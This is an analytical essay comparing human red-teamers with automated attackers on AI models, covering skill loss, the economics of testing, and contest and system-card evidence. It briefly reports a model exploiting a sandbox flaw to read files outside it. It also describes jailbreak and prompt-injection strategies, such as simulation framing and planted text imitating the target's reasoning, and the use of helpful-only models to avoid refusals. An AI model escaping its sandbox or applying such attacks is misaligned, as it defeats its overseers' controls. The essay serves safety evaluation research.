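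When an automated attacker finds no failures, someone must decide whether the model is secure or the attacker is stuck. This is comparable to the moment when a plant operator has to take over from an automated system, though a red-teamer rarely has to act within seconds, as the operator might. A person who attacks models every week may notice attacks the tool hasn't tried, which someone who has only read its reports for two years may miss.

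Bainbridge was mainly concerned with experienced operators losing their skills, while Beane studied trainees who had trouble acquiring them. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane observed robotic and traditional surgery at five hospitals over two years and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more. Trainees in traditional surgery learned by taking on a growing share of the operation, but robotic surgery left them much less to do. "Residents get ten to twenty times less practice," Beane told UC Santa Barbara. Beane wrote for KevinMD (2018) that only a minority found effective ways around the problem.

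Attack search could serve red-teamers as early hands-on practice serves trainee surgeons, because beginners get immediate feedback and can fail hundreds of times with little consequence. If that practice is how people learn to build scenarios and diagnose failures, a company that automates it may save money now but have nobody to promote in five years. The analogy is imperfect because would-be red-teamers can also practise outside a company by entering public contests, an option trainee surgeons don't have with patients.

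A recent experiment with programmers tests the learning problem more directly. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior developers complete a task with an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant. On a later quiz without AI, the AI group scored 50% and the group that had coded by hand scored 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

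How people used the assistant mattered as much as whether they had it. According to Anthropic, which published the study, four participants who delegated all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. The groups are tiny, and those who asked conceptual questions may already have been better learners. Participants also took the quiz straight after the task, so we don't know whether the gap would last. Still, a trainee who asks why an automated attack worked may learn more than one who only collects successful attacks.

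Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited the code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users did better on the initial task but understood their own code much less well. Among them, novices wrote code as accurate as that of more skilled students, and only questions about the code revealed the difference. Likewise, a manager who judges junior red-teamers by counting successful attacks might be unable to tell a good one from someone who only knows how to start the automated attacker.

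The ability to check a machine's output may also take years to develop. In the developer survey behind *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), between 9.7% and 12.9% of those with up to seven years' experience said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, compared with 50% of those with eight to fifteen years. The survey was small, and the experienced developers had learned to program before AI could do it for them, so years of supervising AI might not produce the same habit.

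*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and linked them to the line-ups of contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are more hopeful, and fit the idea that qualifying for these contests favours people who use AI to support their practice over those who use it to replace practice. Employers could test red-team applicants the same way, without an automated attacker, although this would only identify skilled people and would not train them.

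A shortage of skill could take a long time to show up in ordinary business figures. A red team could find more failures every year while its veterans approach retirement with no successors. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data from AI tools mostly record people applying skills they already have, and show little about whether newcomers are learning them. The paper does not take this as proof that learning is declining.

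### How cheaper search could create more work

Automation could increase the total work for human testers by making it affordable to test systems that now go untested because of the cost. Suppose a red-teaming exercise takes 100 hours of human work, 80 of them spent searching for attacks. If an automated attacker replaces those 80 hours with computing that costs as much as five hours of human work, the exercise costs a quarter as much and needs only 20 human hours. If customers then order six times as many exercises, total human work rises by 20%.

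How strongly demand must respond depends on two ratios:

$$\varepsilon > \frac{\ln(L_0/L_1)}{\ln(C_0/C_1)}$$

*L* is the human hours per exercise and *C* is the cost per exercise, where 0 marks values before automation and 1 marks values after. ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which orders grow when the price falls by 1%. Here the threshold is ln 5 / ln 4, or about 1.16. Autor and Thompson assume an elasticity above 1 in their model, but acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks might instead have fallen because customers had all the accounting they wanted.

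Demand for red-teaming could well pass this threshold. A company that builds an email assistant on somebody else's model may never have paid for a test, and its assistant has its own tools, permissions and ways to fail. Böhme and Falk note that fuzzing a program for the first time finds most of its vulnerabilities with relatively little computing. Similarly, the first test of an obscure model should find much more for the same effort than the hundredth test of a famous one. Somebody would have to judge, explain and help to fix the findings from these first tests, so the remaining human work per exercise might grow. If it rose from 20 hours to 40, orders would only need to grow by more than two and a half times.

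Automation may also create new kinds of work. Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them. While 45% described doing familiar work faster, 36.9% described work that had been beyond their reach and 12.4% described new work centred on building for and directing AI agents. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI tools, and they don't show whether Microsoft needs more developers as a result. Still, they make it plausible that a red-teamer with an automated attacker would take on more ambitious tests as well as quicker ones.

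The assumption of 20 human hours may not hold. If AI models also take over most of the judging and triage, leaving only two human hours per order, orders would have to grow more than fiftyfold to keep the same amount of human work. Perez and colleagues already automated the judging of offensive language in 2022. Many of the new customers may also be content with a fully automated scan, and their own software engineers may fix what it finds. Cheaper search could therefore greatly increase the amount of red-teaming while reducing the number of red-teamers.

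### Evidence that would count against each theory

| Theory | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Good-Turing estimate | An unchanged attacker keeps finding new kinds of failure much more often than the estimate predicts |
| Exponential cost of discovery | Each doubling of an unchanged attacker's attempts finds more new kinds than the doubling before |
| People are better at changing the search space | Given the same description of a system, automated attackers identify as many untested threats as experts do |
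| Displacement in the task model | Machines take over the search, and people's share of red-teaming costs holds steady without any new human tasks |
| Expertise framework | Pay falls in red-teaming jobs that lose their easy tasks and keep their hard ones |
| Bainbridge's loss of skill | Reviewers who stopped writing attacks years ago spot a stuck attacker as often as those who still write them |
| Beane's lost apprenticeship | Recruits who trained by supervising automated attackers do as well without them as recruits who learned by hand |
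| Cheap search raises demand for people | The number of systems tested multiplies while total paid human hours fall |

A fall in the number of red-teamers could mean that automation has displaced them, that customers have all the testing they want, or that the job has become too difficult for most applicants. Pay would help distinguish these explanations, because it should rise if qualified people are scarce and fall if customers have stopped buying. A drop in entry-level hiring would show that beginners have fewer places to learn, but researchers would have to test beginners' unassisted skill to find out whether they had learned less.

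## Trials of human and automated attackers on the same AI models

Since 2024, researchers have several times set people and automated attackers on the same models to see which succeed more often, and the winner has changed. Experienced red-teamers easily beat automated attacks in August 2024, and human contestants as a group were still ahead in October 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red, its self-play attacker, had broken 84% of the scenarios in a copy of a public contest, compared with 13% for people.

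The trials differed in who attacked, how often they tried, what they knew and what counted as a success. These differences explain much of why the results, read in order, seem to show machines taking over from people.

### Two early trials with opposite winners

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared human red-teamers with six automated attacks at jailbreaking Llama 3 8B, a small open model protected in turn by four different defences. The attackers tried to get the model to answer each of 240 harmful requests from a standard list. Scale AI, the company behind the study, gave each request to a red-teamer for up to 30 minutes. A second person started from scratch if the first had only partly succeeded, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected the result. Most of the red-teamers had already tested at least three leading models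 before those models were released.

On the three defences that allowed a direct comparison, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. Their successful jailbreaks took 13 to 17 minutes on average. On the fourth defence, Cygnet, people succeeded with 70.4% of the requests. Cygnet's developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but in a different setup.

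The people had one large advantage, which was that they could hold a conversation. Each automated attack had to work in a single message, and 91.6% of the people's successful jailbreaks took more than one turn. An automated multi-turn attack already existed, but Li and colleagues left it out because its inventors had not yet released the code. The trial therefore shows that the defences were weak against conversation. It doesn't show that people would have won if the machines could have conversed too, and the researchers themselves urge caution about the comparison. (Two of the automated attacks had an advantage of their own, since they could use the model's internal workings.)

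They also found that Cygnet held up better against automated attacks than one of the other defences, but people broke Cygnet more often than that other defence. A developer who chose between the two based only on automated results would have picked the one that was weaker against people.

The same red-teamers did less well when the subject was technical. Li and colleagues gave them 240 hours in total to recover hazardous biological knowledge from a model trained to forget it. On 43 questions, their success rate was 25.6 points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than their own rate against any of the four defences in the main test. None of them had technical experience in biosecurity, which Li and colleagues suspect held them back.

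By contrast, automation did better in a much larger dataset. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of activity on Crucible, a free practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. Its 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret string of characters. Only 1.97% of the attempts worked. The main comparison counts each pairing of a user and a challenge once, however many attempts the user made. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used any automation and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand.

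Users chose their own method, so this was not a controlled trial. Somebody who writes a program to attack a puzzle is probably more skilled and more determined than somebody who types in a few guesses and leaves. The labels may add to the problem because they partly reflect persistence. Mulla and colleagues first labelled any session with more than 1,000 attempts as automated and any session with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and language models to sort the less obvious sessions.

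Of the 347 "automated" pairs, 187 mixed programs with work by hand. Users solved 63.1% of these mixed pairs and 76.9% of the purely automated ones. People may have switched methods because a challenge was hard, so the difference is not evidence that human involvement lowers the success rate.

Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The automated average can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. If the manual average is correct, the automated one was closer to 70. That is still about nine times the manual average, and the extra attempts alone could give automated sessions a higher solve rate.

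Solutions were often faster by hand, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automation. However, few people would write a program for a puzzle they could solve in two minutes. Solve rates also varied a lot between challenges. Users working by hand did better on five of the 30. On another, all 17 users who worked by hand failed, while nine of the 16 who used automation succeeded.

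### Two contests and a replica

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reports a prompt injection contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It compares the contestants with an automated search method on 29 scenarios, which combined several models with several defences. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded. The automated method succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, with up to 800 queries to the target in each.

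Contestants won this comparison despite having less information than the search method in some respects. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The search method received the confidence scores of the detectors it was trying to get past.

The human participants also had more attempts. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and it counted as a human success if any of them broke it. The search method had a single run at each scenario, and according to the paper, several independent runs would probably have improved its result considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search method, and the other two did worse than the search method. Even this comparison is rough, according to the paper, because people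 put different amounts of effort into different scenarios.

The next contest, which Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, had no automated attacker, but it supplied the human data for OpenAI's comparison. Across all 13 models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus, contestants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%.

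The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so an average over all contestants is a poor measure of what a good red-teamer can do.

For its July 2026 test, OpenAI built an internal copy of this contest and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, one of the 13 models. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5, the model from which it had trained GPT-Red, as an attacker. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without testing it first, it did about as well as the human contestants. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red, which could also test drafts, did better still.

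The table sets the five trials side by side.

| Trial | Target | Attackers | Attempts | Information | Incentive | Result and unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, August 2024 | Llama 3 8B with four defences | Experienced red-teamers; six automated attacks | Up to three people per request, 30 minutes each | People had a chat window; two automated attacks used the model's internals | Commissioned work | People 19.6 to 65.4 points ahead on three defences; share of 240 requests |
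| Mulla and colleagues, April 2025 | 30 challenges on various models | 1,674 users, by hand or with programs | 214,271 | The model's replies | Free practice site, also used for contests | Any automation 69.5%, by hand 47.6%; pairs of user and challenge |
| *The Attacker Moves Second*, October 2025 | Several models with defences | Over 500 contestants; one search method | Search: up to 800 queries per scenario | People saw the agent's reasoning and actions, but no model names | $20,000 in prizes | People together 100%, best person 75%, search 69%; share of 29 scenarios |
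| Dziemian and colleagues, March 2026 | 13 models, 41 scenarios | 464 contestants | About 272,000 | The conversation so far and the exact action to cause, but no model names | $40,000 in prizes | 3.2% of attempts |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.1 in a copy of that contest | GPT-Red; the contest's participants | GPT-Red could test drafts before its final attack | GPT-Red could query the target | Contest prizes for the people | GPT-Red 84%, people 13%; share of scenarios |

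### Why the result reversed

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the figure for automated attackers rose from 69% to 84%, while the figure for human red-teamers fell from 100% to 13%. Red-teamers can't have become that much worse in nine months, so the fall in the human figure needs more explanation than the rise in the automated one.

Much of the fall probably comes from how the two trials combined people's results. If each of *k* people has a chance *p* of breaking a scenario, and they work independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

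$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If 100 people each have a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, and they succeed or fail independently, at least one of them will break it 99.4% of the time. One paper could therefore report the average individual's success rate as 5%, while another reports the group's as 99%. Real contestants' successes overlap more than this calculation assumes, since many of them know the same tricks, but the gap between the two rates is still large.

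The October figure of 100% counts all the contestants as one attacker. The July figure of 13% is harder to interpret, because OpenAI's announcement calls it a share of scenarios, while its technical paper describes the same comparison in terms of an average attack success rate. The contest's records suggest that the contestants' combined rate was higher. Dziemian and colleagues compiled a collection of successful attacks with at most nine for each model in each scenario, and it contains 109 against GPT-5.1. Contestants must therefore have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 scenarios. The model faced at most 37, so their combined rate was at least 35%.

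The human figure could have been much higher, because the 109 attacks may have been spread over more scenarios. If OpenAI's copy used the same scenarios and rules, counting the July result the October way would give 84% for GPT-Red and somewhere between 35% and 100% for people. GPT-Red could therefore have a large lead or none.

The human and automated attackers also had unequal numbers of attempts. Together, the 464 contestants made an average of about 590 attempts on each combination of model and scenario, which is only one or two per person if spread evenly. The search method in October was allowed 800 queries. GPT-Red could test drafts on GPT-5.1, and only its final attack counted. If the human figure is an average over many people's attacks, it also includes their failed experiments.

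GPT-5.1 also joined the contest only for the second wave and drew the fewest attempts. Against several other models, contestants began to succeed more often somewhere between the 4,000th and 9,000th attempt, possibly because they had found a reusable strategy. They may have run out of time before this happened with GPT-5.1.

Results also depend on the target. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that, in a wider set of tests, the October search method succeeded in 100% of cases against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro but in only 47% against GPT-5 Mini with one of the defences. The two contests also defined success differently. In October, an attack succeeded if the agent took the harmful action. In most scenarios of the later contest, the agent also had to hide the action from the user. Only about half of the attacks that got Gemini 2.5 Pro to act met this extra condition, and only about a quarter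 of those that got Claude Opus 4.5 to act. The stricter rule lowers the human success rate in the later contest, but it can't explain why GPT-Red did better than people in the same scenarios, provided that OpenAI applied the same rule to both.

Automated attackers did improve, however, and the best evidence comes from a comparison with no human attackers. OpenAI tested GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 against the same target in the same copied scenarios, and GPT-Red succeeded more often after the same number of test queries. The October search method used an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, so a model trained for the job, with a stronger starting point, would be expected to beat it. Running GPT-Red on the 29 scenarios from October would show how much of the rise from 69% to 84% comes from the attacker and how much from the targets.

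GPT-Red may also have had an advantage from its training. OpenAI trained it against a range of the company's earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, which included either GPT-5.1 itself or close relatives of it. The contestants didn't know which company's model they were attacking.

Finally, OpenAI built the attacker, the target and the copy of the contest, and reported the score itself. A copy can differ from the original in many small ways, such as how strict the judge is or whether the target reasons before it answers (the contest switched reasoning off for GPT-5.1). OpenAI did have a good basis for an accurate copy, because it had helped with the contest and Gray Swan, the host, gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. But the evidence would be much stronger if an outside group ran GPT-Red on the original platform.

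The other organisers had interests too. Scale AI, whose study favoured people, sells red-teaming by human experts. Dreadnode, whose data favoured automation, offers an automated red-teaming service. *The Attacker Moves Second* has two authors from HackAPrompt, which is known for its human contests, although others came from AI developers and built the automated attacks. These interests are a good reason to look at the choice of unit before the score, though they don't make the results wrong.

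The trials are good evidence that the best automated attacker now beats a typical contestant at finding prompt injections for a scenario someone else has set. There is much weaker evidence that it beats several hundred contestants working in parallel, which is the comparison that matters to a developer deciding whether to hold another contest.

### What automated services miss

Most companies can't use GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps for internal use. They can use commercial or open-source services, which do much worse on realistic applications. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these services (Promptfoo, Dreadnode, PyRIT and DeepTeam) on ten open-source applications built by independent developers, including an email assistant, an online shop and a trading agent. The researchers wrote 46 scenarios for these applications, each with a security rule that the attacker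 had to get the agent to break.

They ran every service three times on every scenario and reset the application before each run. Software checked for the actual harm, such as customer data in an outgoing email, and ignored the service's own report of whether it had succeeded. Three of the services succeeded in 25.4% of their runs and the fourth in 21.0%.

Combining the services helped little. The two best each broke 15 scenarios at least once, and all four together broke 18. If their failures had been independent, the four would have broken about 35. All four broke the same 12 scenarios, and none broke any of the 14 involving a banking assistant, a smart home or an agent that manages computer clusters. A company that buys a second service to check the first may therefore learn less than it expects.

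Some of this overlap arises because certain scenarios were easy and others hard. No people attacked the same applications, so it is unclear how many weaknesses the services missed. The 28 unbroken scenarios may contain weaknesses that a person would have found, or the agents may have been safe against this kind of attack. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat a failed run as a failure to demonstrate an attack and draw no conclusion about the agent's security. The proven misses are in the six scenarios where some services succeeded and others never did. *The Attacker Moves Second* provides clearer cases, since contestants found working attacks in the nine scenarios where the search method had failed.

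The low scores also reflect a tight limit on attempts. The service could plant only one attack per run when the attack had to go into outside content, such as a product review, though it had up to ten turns when it could talk to the agent directly. GPT-5.5 did no better than human contestants when it had to write an attack without testing it, so services working under a similar restriction are likely to struggle. The 25% and GPT-Red's 84% come from different targets and rules, so the gap between them doesn't measure how far the services are behind.

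### Attacking models that refuse

An automated attacker built on an ordinary language model may also refuse to attack. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write a prompt injection can look like one. Zhou and colleagues used GPT models as the attackers in their main tests because some newer models may refuse to write the necessary inputs. They give this as a reason for their choice, not as a measured result, so it doesn't show how common such refusals are.

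Developers can get around the problem more easily than outsiders. In some experiments, OpenAI used an internal "helpful-only" model as the attacker, which tries to carry out any request. *The Attacker Moves Second* likewise trained one of its attackers from a model without safety training. An independent tester with an ordinary subscription may have to choose an older or less restricted model, ask the developer for special access or write the attacks by hand.

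An attacking model's refusals can also make the target look safer than it is. If the attacker declines to write 90 of 100 planned attacks and the other ten fail, a careless report would give a success rate of zero out of 100, even though the target faced only ten attacks. Someone has to read the attacker's output, or at least count the attacks it wrote, before anyone draws conclusions about the target.

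### What the organisers decided in advance

In all of these trials, the organisers chose the threat before the attackers started. Li and colleagues took their 240 requests from an existing list. For the contest in the March 2026 paper, Gray Swan designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. They decided where an attacker could plausibly plant text, built the surroundings from real software projects and records of real coding sessions, and specified the harmful action down to the exact command. OpenAI then copied this setup. GPT-Red's 84% therefore measures how well it searched within scenarios that people had already designed. Neither GPT-Red nor the contestants had to think of the threats themselves, such as an email assistant hiding an urgent deadline from its user.

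A fairer test of the whole job of red-teaming would give human and automated attackers an unfamiliar application and ask them what could go wrong with it. It would be hard to score, because the organisers could no longer check for one predetermined action, and judges would have to compare the seriousness of unrelated failures.

The success rates also don't show whether either side found a new kind of failure. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks in their collection, all from one contestant. The attacks presented the situation to the model as a simulation, and with small changes they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The usual count records 63 successes, but a developer would probably treat them as one important discovery. The researchers also used language models to sort the contest's attempts into 27 strategies, then checked the results manually.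 Sorting GPT-Red's attacks the same way would show whether it used strategies that no contestant tried.

Contestants also used the one new class of attack that OpenAI credits to GPT-Red, planted text that imitates the target's own reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues identified this strategy in nearly 14,000 of the contestants' attempts in late 2025. It succeeded in 4.3% of those attempts, the highest rate of the 27 strategies. Neither paper gives dates that show whether a person or GPT-Red found it first.

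## What developers disclose about who tests their models

When developers release an important model, they usually publish a system card, a technical report on what the model can do and how they tested it. System cards provide evidence of everyday practice that a contest with ready-made scenarios can't, but each developer decides what to include. Ahmad and colleagues, describing OpenAI's practice in 2024, list what a developer might disclose about a red-teaming exercise: which versions people tested and when, the subjects they covered, their backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions. The list leaves out how many people took part, how long they worked, and how much of the searching a machine did.

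The table's details on five releases between June and November 2026 come from the developers, outside testers and people who read the system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers one release. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, covers part of the testing of its successor. Mowshowitz (2026) comments on the card for Anthropic's newest models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and the company Digital Applied (2026) read the 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

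| Release | Outside testers | Amount or kind of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Red-teamers who attacked the safeguards against hacking | 200 attempts per scenario in an adaptive test of prompt injection |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | UK AI Security Institute; Apollo Research | Alignment tests by both; the institute also tested how well people can monitor the model |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November | METR; UK AI Security Institute | METR on capabilities; separate trials with 16 participants per scenario |
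| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | SecureBio | Biology tests over 18 days |
| Beam, November | Gray Swan; Irregular; Handshake; Mercor | 1,500 hours of red-teaming by people; up to 200 automated attempts per scenario |

Nobody can add up hours, days, participants and attempts, so these figures don't give the share of the work that people did.

The table includes experts who took part in trials of Mythos 5.2. Instead of attacking the model, they used it openly on hard scientific problems so that Anthropic could see how much it helped them. According to results quoted by Mowshowitz, 13 of the 16 participants in one biology scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, though no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.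 An automated attacker can't replace these participants, because the trial measures how much the model helps a person.

Outside testers also report behaviour that an attack success rate would not capture. An Anthropic partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment it was working in, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

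### How Reflection tested Beam

Reflection's first model, Beam, has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an unusually full account of the model's testing, covering a commissioned automated attacker, hired testers, staff, a recurring contest and a public bug bounty. One of Anthropic's system cards also has separate sections on external red-teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty.

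The automated attacker was Gray Swan's Shade. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan prepared 50 scenarios on biological weapons, 50 on chemical weapons, 100 on hacking, and 50 on persuasion and other harmful content. Shade could send Beam up to 200 messages per scenario, spread over several conversations, or up to 50,000 in total. The breakdown by subject adds up to 150 tasks each for biology and chemistry, so Gray Swan may have drawn the 50 from a larger set. Gray Swan also took 85 records of agents at work and had Shade plant an injection in each.

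Few individual attempts succeeded, and fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios had even one success. In the other areas, Shade eventually found a working attack in most scenarios. Reflection reports success rates per attempt and per scenario, and recommends using the per-attempt rate only to measure how often attacks work.

Handshake and Mercor, two companies that recruit people for AI work, supplied the hired testers. Handshake provided 1,000 hours and Mercor 500, together about nine months of full-time work for one person. The testers covered 13 kinds of harm, or about 115 hours for each if they divided their time evenly. They attacked several versions of the model during development and the final one, and Reflection used the failures from earlier rounds in training. Reflection doesn't say how many people worked those hours or how many failures they found.

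Reflection's own exercise produced more than 2,000 attempts over 96 hours, about 21 an hour. At that rate, 50,000 attempts would take roughly 2,400 hours, well over the time Reflection bought from both companies. The comparison is rough because staff used automated attackers for some kinds of harm, and the 96 hours could be working time or elapsed time. Staff then checked whether the violations found by the automated attackers broke Reflection's policy.

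The contest and the bug bounty brought in people whom Reflection had not chosen. Participants in the bounty attack agents in real use, whereas Gray Swan replayed recorded tasks for its automated test. The bounty was still running when Reflection published its report.

### What people added to the automated tests

The hired testers' clearest contribution was to cover child safety, radiological and nuclear weapons, and coercive control, which Shade did not. For most of these subjects, the difference came from what Reflection ordered from Gray Swan, which could presumably write scenarios for them too. Child safety is harder to hand over to an automated attacker, because the law restricts what anyone may generate, even in a test. Reflection limited this testing to text that it could legally use for red-teaming, and worked with specialists on the prompts.

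Some of those prompts were harmless, such as questions from parents about how to recognise grooming and disclosures from people who had suffered abuse. The model fails on these prompts if it refuses to help, but an automated attacker rewarded for harmful answers gets no reward for finding those refusals.

People also shaped the automated tests. In one, Reflection prepared ten scenarios for each kind of harm and had a language model play a malicious user. The model started with a legitimate request, then pursued the harmful goal for up to 15 turns, adapting to Beam's answers. Beam went along with the harm in 14.5% of cases, averaged across scenarios and kinds of harm. The rate was 0% in a simpler test, where Beam had to continue a prewritten record from the point where an unsafe action was due. The two tests used different scoring rules, so the gap doesn't come entirely from the adaptive user.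 Still, a developer with only the simpler test would have had no failures to study.

It is much less clear whether human testers found anything in their 1,500 hours that Shade missed. To show that, Reflection would have to publish a list of failures that says whether people or Shade found each one first, and whether the other found it too. Reflection paid for the hours, but that is weak evidence of their value, since a company may also buy human testing to reassure customers. Reflection also used the failures people found in training, but that doesn't show Shade missed them, because Shade also tested Beam throughout its development.

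### The case for people in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers for its major models since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In OpenAI's account of this work, Ahmad and colleagues list four purposes: finding new risks, testing safeguards, adding specialist knowledge and providing an independent assessment.

Their example of a new risk is GPT-4o, a voice model that sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. Nobody had to defeat a safeguard to cause this. An automated attacker might have triggered the failure thousands of times without flagging it, unless someone had already set the judge to check for a change of voice.

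Testing safeguards mostly means searching for attacks, so automated attackers serve this purpose best. In the DALL-E tests, red-teamers got past the defences against sexual images by asking for innocent things that look similar. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

Specialist knowledge is harder to replace when whoever judges an answer has to know whether it would work in a laboratory or a court. A test's independence depends on who runs it and who pays for it. If OpenAI attacks its own model with GPT-Red, the test is no more independent than one by OpenAI's staff. An outside group could use an automated attacker and still be independent.

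Ahmad and colleagues also describe how developers turn human findings into automated tests. People write the first examples by hand, a model generates many more, and the developer runs the collection on later models. Whether a developer tests manually or uses an existing test depends partly on how much it trusts that test, and Ahmad and colleagues expect such tests to improve. On this account, developers need outside experts most when a product gains a new ability, such as speaking or editing images, and less as reliable tests for that ability accumulate. The amount of human work then depends on how quickly developers add new abilities.

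Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (January 2025) draws on a broader range of systems, since the company's red team tests finished products as well as models. The team recommends automation to cover more of the possible risks, and it built PyRIT, an open-source tool that generates and scores attacks. But it also argues that people should stay closely involved, for reasons beyond the search for attacks. Language models can recognise hate speech reasonably well but are less reliable on specialised subjects such as medicine. People who know a language and culture can recognise harms that a test written for English speakers would miss. Judging how a chatbot's reply might affect a user in distress also takes some emotional understanding.

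Microsoft supports these lessons with case studies rather than a comparison of human and automated testers, and AI models have improved a great deal since January 2025. Developers have already automated part of the testing that calls for emotional understanding. In September 2026, OpenAI included a mental-health test with simulated adversarial users in the GPT-6 Astra card. A person still has to decide which replies to a distressed user are good, but the test can then run without a human tester.

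### Outsiders with access that users don't get

SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much can depend on the version testers receive. OpenAI uses two layers of protection against biological misuse. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate classifiers check what passes between the model and the user. Testers of the finished product can't easily tell which layer stopped a request.

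SecureBio received several versions of the model on October 26, 2026, including one with the biological classifiers switched off. This version rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening, unlike earlier models SecureBio had tested the same way. SecureBio gave OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the benchmark, and released the model on November 17, four days after SecureBio's final report.

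The versions with all safeguards in place refused throughout, so an attacker limited to the finished product could have run this benchmark any number of times without seeing the problem. The weakness mattered because anyone who got past the classifiers would have faced no other protection. SecureBio found it without an ingenious attack, by using special access and comparing the results with those of earlier models. With that access, software could have run the benchmark and flagged the change.

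Special access also has drawbacks. Ahmad and colleagues warn that results from an early version of a model may be obsolete once the developer adds its safeguards. SecureBio also had only 18 days between its first access and its final report. Outside testers with so little time have a strong reason to automate what they can and reserve people for explaining the results.

### Outsiders who review the safety evidence

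Some outside work now involves no attacks. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's case that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend. Anthropic made this case in a long section of its *Risk Report* (2026), using eight main claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they keep hidden, and another is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

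METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had also shown METR examples withheld from the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

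METR had to ask whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and whether the same tests would have come out differently if the conclusion were false. A higher or lower attack success rate would not have settled these questions. Red-teamers use a similar skill when they ask whether a failed search means that the model is secure or that the attacker got stuck. But a review like METR's probably needs only a few people, with broad technical knowledge and the developer's trust, so it is little help to a contestant whose main skill is writing prompt injections.

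OpenAI moved in the same direction in November 2026 with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. None of the four mainly supplies jailbreaks. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them, and Goodfire and Transluce for tools that help people understand how models work.

Reviewers without private access can still examine what developers publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how open the documents were and whether outsiders could verify them, but did not test the models. The METR review suggests that relying on published documents limits such work, since METR changed its view of the monitoring after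 seeing examples that the public could not see.

Models may also take over the work of reviewing evidence. Anthropic's risk report contains a section in which its model Claude reviews the risk assessment. A model can read a long argument quickly and look for gaps in it, but in this case Anthropic's own model was reviewing Anthropic's argument about the safety of its models.

### Whether an automated test could satisfy the EU's code

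European rules give developers a reason to keep using outside testers, however much of the testing is automated. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers who sign it agree to have both their own staff and qualified, independent outside evaluators test these models.

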